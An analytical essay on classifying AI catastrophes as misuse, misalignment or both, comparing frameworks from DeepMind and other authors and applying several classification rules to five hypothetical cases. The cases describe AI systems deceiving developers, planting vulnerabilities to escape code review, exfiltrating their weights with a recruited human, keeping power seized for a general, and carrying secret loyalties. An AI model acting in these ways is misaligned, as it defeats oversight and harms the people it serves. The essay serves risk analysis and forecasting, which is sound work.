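# AI catastrophes that are both misuse and misalignment: how to classify and count them

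## What misuse and misalignment mean, and five cases that mix them

People who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe usually sort the possibilities by who meant harm. If a terrorist gets an AI system to help him make a more contagious virus, that is called *misuse*, because he meant harm and the system did what he asked. Now suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its factories, and the system acts against the company because training gave it goals that nobody there wanted. That is called *misalignment*, because no person meant harm. Estimates of catastrophic risk usually keep the two apart, and so do AI companies when they plan their safeguards.

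Many imaginable catastrophes fit both descriptions. For example, a general might order an AI to seize the government for him, and the AI might seize it and then refuse to hand it over. This looks like misuse because the general meant harm, and like misalignment because the AI disobeyed him. Classifying it more precisely requires exact definitions of both words.

### The two definitions

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm or seize power illegitimately. That person may be a user of someone else's system, an insider at the company that makes it, or the developer. Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for reasons internal to the system or its training. Those intentions may be bad, so an AI that works against the murderer using it is misaligned with him, even if everyone else benefits. A mixed case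 is a catastrophe caused partly by misalignment and partly by misuse, the fear of misuse, or recklessness.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use the words a little differently. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, an AI is aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. But designers and users can want opposite things. An AI that helps a terrorist despite its designer's prohibition is doing what only its user wants. The case is misuse either way, because the harmful purpose came from the user, but calling the AI "aligned" is unclear unless one specifies with whom.

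### Google DeepMind's four areas

A more detailed set of definitions comes from Google DeepMind, one of the large AI developers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort its dangers into four areas:

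- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the AI to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. A hacker who gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure is their example.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer. It might give confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny and that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
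- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues give the word "knowingly" a technical meaning. An AI's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a detector to find it in the system's internal activity. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an AI that jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the reason for the harm lies outside the AI. The phrase "internal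 to it or its training" in the definition of misalignment above makes the same distinction.

The areas group risks by how they can be addressed. Against misuse, a developer can restrict access, monitor users and protect the model from theft. Against misalignment, it can improve training and oversight, and treat its own AI as an untrusted insider. Because of this grouping, the same outcome can fall into several areas. The first International AI Safety Report discussed loss of control over AI as a separate topic. Shah and colleagues class it as misuse if somebody causes it on purpose, as misalignment if an AI escapes control without being told to, and as a structural risk if humanity gradually cedes control.

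They also acknowledge that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Overlaps are the more obvious problem for counting catastrophes, but some catastrophes also fit none of the four areas. One example is the head of an AI company building a perfectly obedient AI and using it to overthrow the government, which is about the worst thing an AI developer could do. Misuse requires a user to act against the developer's intent, and misalignment requires the AI to do so, but here both are carrying out that intent. The coup isn't a mistake, because the AI knows what it is doing and its maker wants it done. Nor is it a structural risk, which they describe as harm that "no human or AI intends".

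The omission is understandable because the paper is a developer's plan, and its safeguards depend on the developer wanting them to work. A company cannot easily lock itself out of its own model. The omission matters only when someone uses the definitions for another purpose, such as adding up the total risk. It is also unclear exactly which cases are omitted, because "the intent of the developer" assumes that a company has a single intent. An engineer who plots behind the board's back is acting against the developer, so that case is ordinary misuse. If the chief executive plots with half the board, it is unclear whose intent counts as the developer's.

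Researchers and at least one AI developer take seriously the case of a developer who seizes power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people with sole control of an aligned AGI could take control of humanity if they chose, and they doubt that any human should be trusted with that much power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses the case in its published "constitution" for how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

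Some definitions do cover the developer's coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misuse by the human intent to cause harm, whoever the human is, and names corporations and states among the possible culprits. Its definition of misalignment varies. In the abstract, a misaligned AI is one that pursues outcomes that "conflict with human values, irrespective of developer intentions", which would include the obedient coup-making AI. Later, the paper says misalignment risks occur "despite good human intentions", which would exclude the general's treacherous AI, because the general's intentions were bad. It lists the concentration of power under another heading, systemic risks. This would probably not trouble Grey and Segerie, who expect most real risks to combine several causes and offer the categories as an aid to explanation, but the categories are harder to assign probabilities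 to as a result.

There are many other schemes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier work, including some schemes with two headings and one with six. One scheme groups accidents with malicious use and separates both from AI with misaligned goals. Another sorts by accountability, with a heading for "willful indifference" and separate ones for weaponization by criminals and by states. None of these schemes is wrong, but a probability for "misuse" may cover quite different events depending on the scheme.

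### Structural risk

Before it became usual to pair misuse with misalignment, people often paired it with *accident*, meaning any harm from an AI system that behaved in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both ideas direct attention to the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, which is only the last step in what is often a much longer causal chain. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition among actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault. A danger is structural if it would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently.

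Their best example is a small-scale one, a crash in early 2018 in which a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The last step alone looks like a technical accident, but it followed from a reckless decision, which was itself partly a response to market pressure.

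The post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* goes further. It attributes the large majority of existential risk from AI (the "x-risk" of the title) to structural causes, as with climate change, and predicts irresponsible and negligent deployment. This is a personal judgement, which the title labels "quick thoughts". One can accept that structural pressure often makes misuse and misalignment more likely without accepting any particular estimate of its share of the risk.

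### Takeover and catastrophe

Who ends up in control is a separate question from who caused the harm. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity on their own behalf. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI that obeys them to gain lasting, illegitimate control.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws much the same distinction and clarifies it by describing three kinds of loss. People suffer *domination* when another party holds illegitimate power over them, and *incapacitation* when they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life. Humanity as a whole suffers *disenfranchisement* when humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. A dictator with an obedient AI could dominate and incapacitate billions of people but would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because at least one human would still be deciding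 where civilisation goes, whereas no human would be after an AI takeover. Bales also remarks in a note that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control. He leaves open how much better or worse it might be, which is an awkward question for the general's case.

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. It is simpler to use "catastrophe" for anything at or above the lower threshold, including both kinds of takeover. A coup in one small country would then not count unless it spread.

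### Five cases

*The careless deployer.* A company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how many of its changes go into the product. The AI learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. The results look excellent, and although an engineer warns that the tests are too easy, the hurried managers give the AI more permissions and less review. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no review at all, and soon nobody can stop it. Most of this story comes from Shah and colleagues, though the ignored warning and the catastrophic ending are additions. They use it to illustrate deceptive alignment, where an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its makers do not share and disempowers them to achieve it. Nobody in the story intends harm, so there is no misuse. But the managers had been warned, so it seems odd to blame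 only the AI.

*The fearful racer.* The head of a laboratory is convinced that a rival will use advanced AI to rule the world if he builds it first. To beat him, she cuts her safety work, and her own AI turns out to be misaligned and takes control. Unlike the careless deployer, she acts out of fear of someone else's misuse. That misuse may exist only in her imagination, since the rival may have been racing because he was afraid of her. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote a military version of this reasoning from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his side would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. Uber's engineers faced a commercial version of the pressure, though they feared an unflattering comparison rather than a rival's misuse of AI.

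*The failed ruler.* The general, who could also be a president or chief executive, tells an AI to seize power for him. The AI does so competently, then keeps the power for itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can carry out a plan for a dictatorship with an AI unless it is aligned with him to some necessary degree. So the AI in this case has to obey, or appear to obey, for quite a while. Observers would see a human takeover in progress until the last moment, when it turns out to be an AI takeover.

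*The recruited helper.* A misaligned AI tries to escape its developer's computers by recruiting a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. The plan starts with the AI, though the person may well believe that he is using the AI as inside help in an ordinary theft. Shah and colleagues give this case as their example of a mixture of misuse and misalignment. They expect that combining the safeguards from both areas will mostly be enough, but they allow that some combinations may need safeguards of their own.

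*The secret loyalty.* An executive covertly trains his company's AI to serve him. The AI deceives everyone else by appearing to serve the company and its customers. *AI Integrity* (2026) classes "sophisticated secret loyalties" as a type of model subversion, alongside systematic ideological bias and basic backdoors. From the executive's side this is misuse, since the AI is aligned with him and he may one day use it to carry out a human takeover. But the rest of the company is also responsible for the AI, and it acts against their intentions because of something in its training. It also meets the technical test for misalignment in Shah and colleagues, who count incorrect training inputs among the intrinsic reasons for bad behaviour and do not require those inputs to be accidental.

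### Why the label matters

Suppose one forecaster estimates the risk from misuse and another estimates the risk from misalignment. The case of the failed ruler might be in either estimate, in both, or in neither. If both forecasters included it, adding their estimates counts it twice. If each assumed the other had included it, the total leaves it out. Rules for classifying mixed cases and the simple arithmetic of overlapping risks are useless for a published estimate if nobody knows which cases its author included.

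The label also affects which safeguards get credit. If the failed ruler is classified as misalignment, alignment research gets the credit for preventing the case, since an AI that really obeyed would have handed the country to the general instead of keeping power. If the case is classified as misuse, the credit goes to whatever keeps such an AI out of a general's hands, which would have prevented both the AI and the general from taking power. In the case of the recruited helper, an aligned AI would never have approached him, whereas a company that screened its users might or might not have caught him. Somebody dividing a safety budget between misuse and misalignment needs to know which of these cases each figure includes.

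## Rules for placing a mixed case in one category

A forecaster can show what a figure includes by adopting a rule that puts each catastrophe in one category. People have proposed several such rules, often in passing, and they give different answers for some of the five cases. To compare them, we need to specify how each case ends. Suppose that the careless deployer, the fearful racer and the general all permanently lose control to their own AIs. The recruited helper gets the weights out, and the AI, running on his computers, takes over. The executive's plan works, and he rules through his secretly loyal AI.

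### Krueger's argument against the dichotomy

David Krueger, an AI researcher, doubts that sorting catastrophes under two headings is worth doing at all. He published *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* in January 2023, and several other people who think about AI risk replied in the comments. "Accident" in the title covers most of what people now call misalignment. His argument has four premises:

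1. An AI catastrophe will probably come from irresponsible, reckless or negligent deployment. That is what to expect from any technology that can badly harm outsiders, unless somebody regulates it.
2. Calling such a catastrophe an accident excuses the people who built and deployed the AI. It suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, when some of them almost certainly did know better and the rest should have.
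3. Calling it misuse suggests that those people had wicked aims and that the technology did exactly what they intended. But almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.
4. People who use the two words treat them as the only two options.

Krueger concludes that the dichotomy misdescribes most of the risk and that people should stop using it without caveats. He later clarified that he objects mainly to the dichotomy and not to either word, so his argument depends heavily on premise 4. His evidence for that premise is that every written use of the words he could recall supported the dichotomy, leaving aside writing that mentions structural risk.

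Most of the replies were about premise 2. John Wentworth said he associates "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he understands industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to let people escape blame, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He granted that "accident" sounds blameless when nobody is deploying a product.

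Steven Byrnes gave more everyday examples of accidents that are someone's fault. A driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare can accidentally hit an IKEA, and President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. But a commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests nobody is at fault.

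Rob Bensinger had a different complaint about "accident": it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. But he liked the proposed replacement, "recklessness", even less. He thought researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for somebody else, and people would argue about the psychology of developers instead of examining the properties of the AI.

This disagreement is about what the word "accident" suggests, and the evidence on both sides is anecdotal. It doesn't need to be settled, because one can use another word, such as "misalignment". Shah and his colleagues didn't use "accident" as a heading when they classified the risks in 2025. "Misalignment" also avoids Krueger's objection to "accident", since an AI can be misaligned whether or not its makers foresaw the problem.

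### The disagreement that remains without the word

To check whether the argument was only about a word, Byrnes asked Krueger to imagine a browser extension that replaced "accident" everywhere with a longer phrase, meaning an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI code did not specifically intend and desire. Krueger said he would still object. He thought the replacement would cause confusion, because people who use the word "accident" often proceed as if it meant something stricter, such as a result that nobody could foresee. He also had a substantive objection, that the phrase assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which rules out many of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

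Byrnes was thinking of one team trying to build one AGI without causing a disaster. He regarded cases where the designers' intent is unclear as edge cases that one can usually put aside. Krueger was thinking of many organisations with incentives to be less careful than they should be. He told Shah that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to take more care, and so to overlook those incentives.

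The two men also disagreed about what to do, and choosing better words can't settle that disagreement. Krueger thought it would be significantly easier for the world to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until somebody could build it safely. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put it off forever, so he wanted a technical manual for building it safely.

Byrnes did accept part of Krueger's conclusion. He agreed, for his own reason, that "accident" and "misuse" make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. He imagined a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each country's AI did what the generals wanted, which was to help win the war even if that meant killing people. Byrnes would not call the result an accident, and he didn't necessarily want to call it misuse either. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers had intended everyone to die,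 and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications.

Krueger's argument refutes the view that two headings cover everything. It is a weaker objection to asking whether misuse or misalignment played a part in a particular catastrophe. He worries about people like those who deploy an AI carelessly or race to deploy it out of fear. Both cases fit the definition of misalignment, though he is right that the label leaves out why they deployed the AI.

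### What people wanted and whether they got it

Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction because when he talks about AI killing everyone, newcomers often assume that somebody must have ordered it, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. He therefore separated cases where the people who turned on an AGI wanted it to kill every human from cases where it did so and they had not wanted that. Extended to other catastrophes, this gives what one might call the *intention rule*: a catastrophe is misuse if the people who turned the AI on wanted it to happen, and misalignment if they did not.

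The rule works well for the careless deployer and the fearful racer. Both wanted a successful product, not a takeover, so their cases are misalignment. The recruited helper's case is also misalignment, because the developer didn't want its AI to escape. The helper also turned the AI on when he started the stolen copy, but he presumably didn't want to be ruled by it, even if he hoped to do some harm with it.

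The general is harder to place because whether he wanted "that" to happen depends on what "that" means. He wanted the violent overthrow of the government but not permanent rule by an AI. Byrnes's original example doesn't have this problem because hardly anyone who wants to rule the world wants everyone in it dead. The secret loyalty is hard to place for a different reason. Among the people who turned the AI on, the executive wanted the takeover but his colleagues did not.

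Bensinger thought the distinction was clearer if one did not focus only on extinction. In his version, the AGI does something sufficiently bad, and the developers either intended it or did not. He counted the mixed case, in which someone tries to become dictator but fails to solve alignment, as an accident, because "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you cannot achieve any of it. Under this *success rule*, a catastrophe is misuse if somebody intended it and got what they intended, and misalignment otherwise.

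Under this rule, the failed ruler's case is misalignment, and the secret loyalty case is misuse because the executive got the takeover he wanted. The other three remain misalignment. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or only being able to predict it, and Bensinger did not reply. The careless deployer's managers had heard a warning, so if being able to predict a harm counts as intending it, and the warning was specific enough, their case looks more like misuse.

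Bensinger's reason for the rule was that the dynamics and the outcome will look basically the same as in any other accident. He is surely right about the outcome, because the general's ambitions no longer matter once the AI is in charge. The claim about the dynamics is weaker, because an AI ordered to seize a country is also given the access, money and soldiers it needs, while the careless deployer's AI had to win its permissions one at a time. The rule also assumes that the general fails completely. If he governs for twenty years before the AI removes him, he got much of what he wanted, and it is not obvious that his case still belongs with the accidents.

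### Who holds power at the end

The *power rule*, based on the distinction between human takeover and AI takeover, ignores motives. It classifies a takeover as misuse if a person or small group ends up in control and as misalignment if AI systems do. It gives the same answers as the success rule for the five cases. The executive's takeover is misuse and the other four are misalignment.

The two rules agree here because a person who plans a takeover usually plans to be in charge afterwards. They disagree if someone who believes AI ought to replace humanity builds an obedient AI and orders it to do so. The success rule makes this misuse because the person got exactly what he intended. Since AI systems would hold power at the end, the power rule makes it misalignment. That seems to misdescribe how the catastrophe came about, because the AI did as its maker asked.

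The power rule also does not help to classify a catastrophe in which nobody takes over. For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a virus that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves existing governments in power. The rule's advantage is that an observer can often apply it without knowing what anyone was thinking. Even then there can be doubt, since an AI may control the person who appears to rule.

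### Which safeguards would have worked

Shah and colleagues group dangers that call for similar safeguards into the same area. A *safeguard rule* based on this grouping would place a catastrophe under misuse if safeguards against misuse would have prevented it, under misalignment if safeguards against misalignment would have, and under both if either kind would have. This rule goes further than Shah and colleagues, who don't present the areas as exclusive categories.

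Motives still matter for choosing safeguards. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment according to who has the bad intent, because defending against bad people is very different from defending against a bad AI. They also hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, while assessing misuse requires looking at how and where people use it. An auditor who studied the general's AI closely might discover that it was going to betray him, but would not learn that he was planning a coup.

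The careless deployer's case is misalignment because better oversight of the AI would have helped the deployer, and restrictions on malicious users would not. The fearful racer's case is also misalignment rather than structural risk, even though a race led her to cut her safety work. Shah and colleagues exclude from structural risk any harm that aligning one system would have prevented, and aligning her AI would have prevented this one. They still want common standards to prevent competition from causing a race to the bottom on safety.

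The remaining three cases come under both headings. In the recruited helper's case, either an aligned AI or tighter security would have kept the weights where they were. In the secret loyalty case, an executive retrains the AI in private. Among other security measures, Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority, which would make this harder. Researchers looking for hidden goals might also find the loyalty afterwards. Keeping the AI away from the general would have prevented everything in his case, while making it loyal to him would have prevented only the betrayal.

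It is not always clear whether a safeguard is against misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues list training a model to refuse harmful requests as a defence against misuse. But a model that refuses the general because its developer forbids coups is also aligned, at least from the developer's point of view. Monitoring is on both lists, because it can catch both bad users and bad AIs. A case's category can also change even if the case itself doesn't. If somebody invents a cheap detector for treacherous AIs next year, safeguards against misalignment will be able to prevent more catastrophes, and those catastrophes will then count as misalignment under the rule.

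### The but-for test

Under the *but-for test*, a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a mixed case, misuse was a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened with the same AI and a benevolent person in place of the one who meant harm. Misalignment was a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened with the original person and an aligned AI, and sometimes both were causes.

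Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the usual ways of thinking about AI risk in much the same terms. People who worry about misuse imagine changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while those who worry about accidents imagine an engineer with more patience, competence or caution. Imagining a better engineer is a little different from replacing the AI, and the difference matters in the case of the careless deployer. Her managers were already benevolent, so replacing them with benevolent people changes nothing, and the test finds only misalignment. But more cautious managers would also have prevented the catastrophe. To detect recklessness, the test needs another rerun with a careful person in it.

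In the fearful racer's case, the person to replace is the rival, if he ever meant any harm. If he had good intentions, she would still race unless she learned of them, because her fear of misuse caused the race and his actual plans mattered only insofar as they affected that fear. Replacing her AI with an aligned one would prevent the takeover. Under this test, the case therefore counts as misalignment alone, even though it began with a fear of misuse.

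The recruited helper's case depends on whether the AI could have recruited someone else. If it couldn't, a benevolent person in his place would have refused and the escape would have failed, so both misuse and misalignment were causes. If a hundred others would have agreed, his malice made no difference. The secret loyalty case depends on whom the aligned AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with the company would have refused the executive's orders, and an honest executive would never have tampered with it, so again both were causes. But if "aligned" means aligned with the executive, the AI already was, so misalignment was not a cause.

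In the general's case, the answer depends on how the outcome is described. Assume that the AI could not have seized the country without his order. If the outcome is that an AI rules the country, both his malice and the AI's misalignment were necessary. If the outcome is that somebody seizes the country illegitimately, it would have happened even with an aligned AI, because the general would be in charge, so only his malice was a cause. Which description to use depends on whether one cares about AI rule in particular or about any illegitimate seizure of power, and the test doesn't settle that.

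### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when each factor would have been enough without the other. In a variant of the general's case, his AI had already decided to overthrow the government as soon as it got into the army's networks, with or without an order, and it gets in on the day he gives his order. The AI would have brought the government down even if the general had been benevolent, and the general would have done so even if the AI had been aligned. If the outcome is the fall of the government, the test therefore implies that neither the general's malice nor the AI's misalignment caused it, even though the case contains no other possible cause.

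Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a well-known problem for theories that explain causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. The best-known theory of that kind is in David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation", which sets aside symmetrical cases like this one because Lewis had no firm opinions about them to test a theory against. Courts have to decide such cases, and in 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard one in which a fire started by a railway had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have burned the property anyway.

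The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in "Causation in Tort Law" (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The general's malice, combined with an AI able and willing to carry out his order, was sufficient for the fall of the government, and the other conditions in that set would not have been enough without the malice. The AI's own ambition, combined with its access to the army's networks, was also sufficient, and the access would not have been enough without the ambition. Both were therefore causes, which is the sensible answer.

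Another way to count the general as a cause would be to describe the outcome more precisely. If his order made the AI move at noon instead of one o'clock, the government would not have fallen at noon without him. Lewis later warned against relying on this, because almost anything can affect the exact time or manner of an event. Almost anything, even traffic on the general's way to work, would then count as a cause.

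For practical purposes, one can keep the but-for test and add a third rerun in which both the person and the AI are replaced. There are then five results to look for:

- The catastrophe disappears whichever of the two one replaces. Both misuse and misalignment were necessary.
- Of the two single replacements, only the benevolent person makes it disappear. Misuse was necessary and misalignment was not.
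- Of the two single replacements, only the aligned AI makes it disappear. Misalignment was necessary and misuse was not.
- It disappears only when one replaces both together. Either would have been enough.
- It never disappears. Some other cause was enough, such as a different AI or pressure from competitors.

The last result often points to structural risk. If five other laboratories were taking the same safety shortcuts as the fearful racer, one of their AIs might have taken over a few months later even if she had behaved better and her AI had been aligned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of situation structural. The catastrophe is again overdetermined, but with more agents involved.

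This makes it harder to define structural risk by a but-for test, as Shah and colleagues partly do. In the altered case, changing one person or one system would not have saved the government either, even though the case involves both a malicious person and a treacherous AI.

### Recording the causes without choosing a label

One can also drop the labels and list what contributed to the catastrophe. This idea comes from a discussion of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Sam Clarke, written with Jess Whittlestone, which argued that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. The post had said that the fatal crash of an Uber car could be well described as an accident. A reader objected that this was too kind to Uber's engineers, because they had put looking good ahead of safety. Clarke mostly agreed, and said he now thought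 that dividing risks into accident, misuse and structure mostly added unnecessary abstraction.

Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of the three. It is unclear what "mostly" would mean in a rule for calling a catastrophe misuse when it was mostly due to malice and an accident when it was mostly due to incompetence. The *causal record* therefore lists only how far each of the three contributed.

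Krueger recommends the same post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, as a good primer on structural risk. The post argues that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger claims that the large majority is, so he must be using the word differently, perhaps to mean that structural causes are especially important in most of the risk. The post allows such a category if the writer makes the usage clear and accepts that the category's boundaries will be vague.

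The record is most useful for catastrophes that did not result from mistakes. In one scenario from the post, competent and well-meaning organisations gradually give AI systems more control to avoid falling behind economically or militarily, until the AIs control the future. The record would list incentives as the cause, rather than malice or incompetence. The power rule would classify this scenario as misalignment, which describes the outcome correctly but explains very little about how it came about.

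The record has a gap when applied to the five cases, because all three of its headings describe people and organisations. In the recruited helper's case, the plan came from the AI, but the record would list only the helper's malice and perhaps some incompetence by the developer, much like the record of an ordinary theft. A fourth heading for the AI's own aims would fix this, though Clarke did not propose one.

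### The verdicts side by side

The table uses the endings given at the start of the section. The but-for column is based on the general's AI needing his order and the other AI having only one possible recruit. The causal record involves some guesswork about how much each factor contributed.

| Case | Intention rule | Success rule | Power rule | Safeguard rule | But-for test | Causal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
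| Careless deployer | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mostly incompetence, some incentives |
| Fearful racer | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mostly incentives, some incompetence |
| Failed ruler | Unclear: he wanted a coup, but not AI rule | Misalignment | Misalignment | Both | Both for AI rule; misuse for any illegitimate seizure | Mostly malice, some incompetence |
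| Recruited helper | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Both | Both | Some malice, some incompetence; AI's plan missing |
| Secret loyalty | Misuse by the executive's wishes, misalignment by his colleagues' | Misuse | Misuse | Both | Both | Mostly malice, some incompetence |

All five rules that assign labels agree on the careless deployer and the fearful racer. Their labels differ only when someone intends harm and the AI also works against someone responsible for it. A forecaster who expects few such catastrophes can use almost any of these rules without changing the totals much.

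### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The intention rule is the best starting point for assigning blame, as long as it is applied to each person separately. The executive is guilty of misuse even though his colleagues are not. The success rule would be a bad choice, because it puts the general with the careless deployer just because his AI turned against him. Courts convict people of attempted murder, and an attempted dictatorship deserves no more leniency. The but-for test is no better, since the general could argue that his AI would have overthrown the government without him. But people can be at fault without wanting the catastrophe. Krueger's point that good intentions are no excuse applies to the careless deployer and the fearful racer, so a fair judgement also needs something like the causal record.

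Forecasters need a rule that puts each catastrophe in one category and that different people will apply the same way. The power rule does this best for takeovers, because people are more likely to agree about who is in charge than about what a coup leader, who may be dead, wanted. The success rule can classify catastrophes in which nobody takes over, such as the terrorist's virus. A misalignment forecast that combines these rules will include some catastrophes that began as coups. Forecasters should tell readers this, because many will otherwise picture only well-meaning companies that lost control.

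Anyone choosing safeguards should start with the but-for test, including the third rerun, and then use the safeguard rule to find specific measures. The third rerun matters most when either cause would have been enough on its own. In the altered version of the general's case, a planner who skipped the third rerun would find that neither keeping the AI away from the general nor aligning the AI would alone have saved the government. He might cut both measures from the budget, although the two together would have worked.

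## Careless deployers and systems that exceed their instructions

The careless deployer's managers ignored an engineer's warning, but they didn't want a catastrophe. "Misuse" is too strong for that, and "accident" seems too weak. In the comments on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Seb Farquhar placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between the two, and Krueger wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. Criminal law has had to divide this middle ground because courts need to distinguish a murderer from a driver who missed a stop sign.

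### Four degrees of fault

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures. It grades people by their state of mind. Applied to a harmful result, the grades are:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious aim is to bring the result about. A terrorist who uses AI to make a deadly virus acts with purpose.
- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not he wants it. A company might sell a dictator an AI that picks targets for drones, knowing that he will use it for a massacre but caring only about the money.
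- **Recklessness:** the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it.
- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it.

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave, so ordinary slips don't count as either. Someone who causes harm without being even negligent has had an innocent accident.

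Misuse requires an intention to do harm, so it clearly covers purpose, and it can reasonably include knowledge too. The Code treats killing someone knowingly as murder, just like killing him on purpose, and the drone company has little defense in saying that its customer planned the massacre. Careless deployers are reckless or negligent. The engineer's managers were reckless if they understood her warning and went ahead to meet a deadline. If they took it for a routine complaint, they were at most negligent. Grey and Segerie have a heading for corporate indifference, where a company accepts a known risk for profit. That is normally recklessness, but it becomes knowledge if the company is practically certain of the harm.

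The Code requires a separate judgment of a person's state of mind for each element of an offence, which helps classify the general. His purpose was to overthrow the government, but if he knew that his AI might turn on him and took the chance, he was only reckless about AI rule. In that case, he was both a misuser and a careless deployer, but for different parts of the same catastrophe.

It is harder to say when a risk is "substantial and unjustifiable". Surgeons knowingly risk killing their patients, usually with good reason, and a developer who races because she fears her rivals will say that she had a good reason too. The Model Penal Code sets no minimum probability. The nature of a risk matters as well as its degree, so a one per cent chance of harm can be trivial if the harm is a dented car but not if it is everyone's death. The Code also allows a murder conviction for recklessness that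 shows extreme indifference to human life, and the usual example is Russian roulette. If the head of a laboratory believed that her new AI had a one in six chance of killing everyone, and she started it without a very good excuse, it would be odd to judge her more leniently than someone who plays Russian roulette with a friend.

Because recklessness depends on awareness, a developer who publishes an estimate of the chance of catastrophe and carries on is easier to convict of it than a competitor who never considered the question. The Code partly closes this loophole by treating a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it is false. A developer who sincerely believes his AI is safe is still at most negligent, which may be fair to him, but his belief doesn't make the AI any less dangerous.

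Degrees of fault are much better for assigning blame than for counting catastrophes. A mixed case can combine misalignment with recklessness, so whether the careless deployer's catastrophe is mixed depends on how her managers interpreted a warning, which no forecaster can predict. Dagon, a commenter on Krueger's post, thought the line between accidental and negligent was "always a bit political" even after the event, because drawing it means assigning blame by comparison with hypothetical worlds. A forecaster will get more consistent totals by counting careless deployment under misalignment and noting separately how careless she expects developers to be.

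### Harmful training that makes a model misaligned

Carelessness lets a misaligned AI do damage, and harmful use can also help create the misalignment. Grey and Segerie mention that misuse can cause misalignment by corrupting the training process, and researchers have since found an unexpectedly easy way for this to happen.

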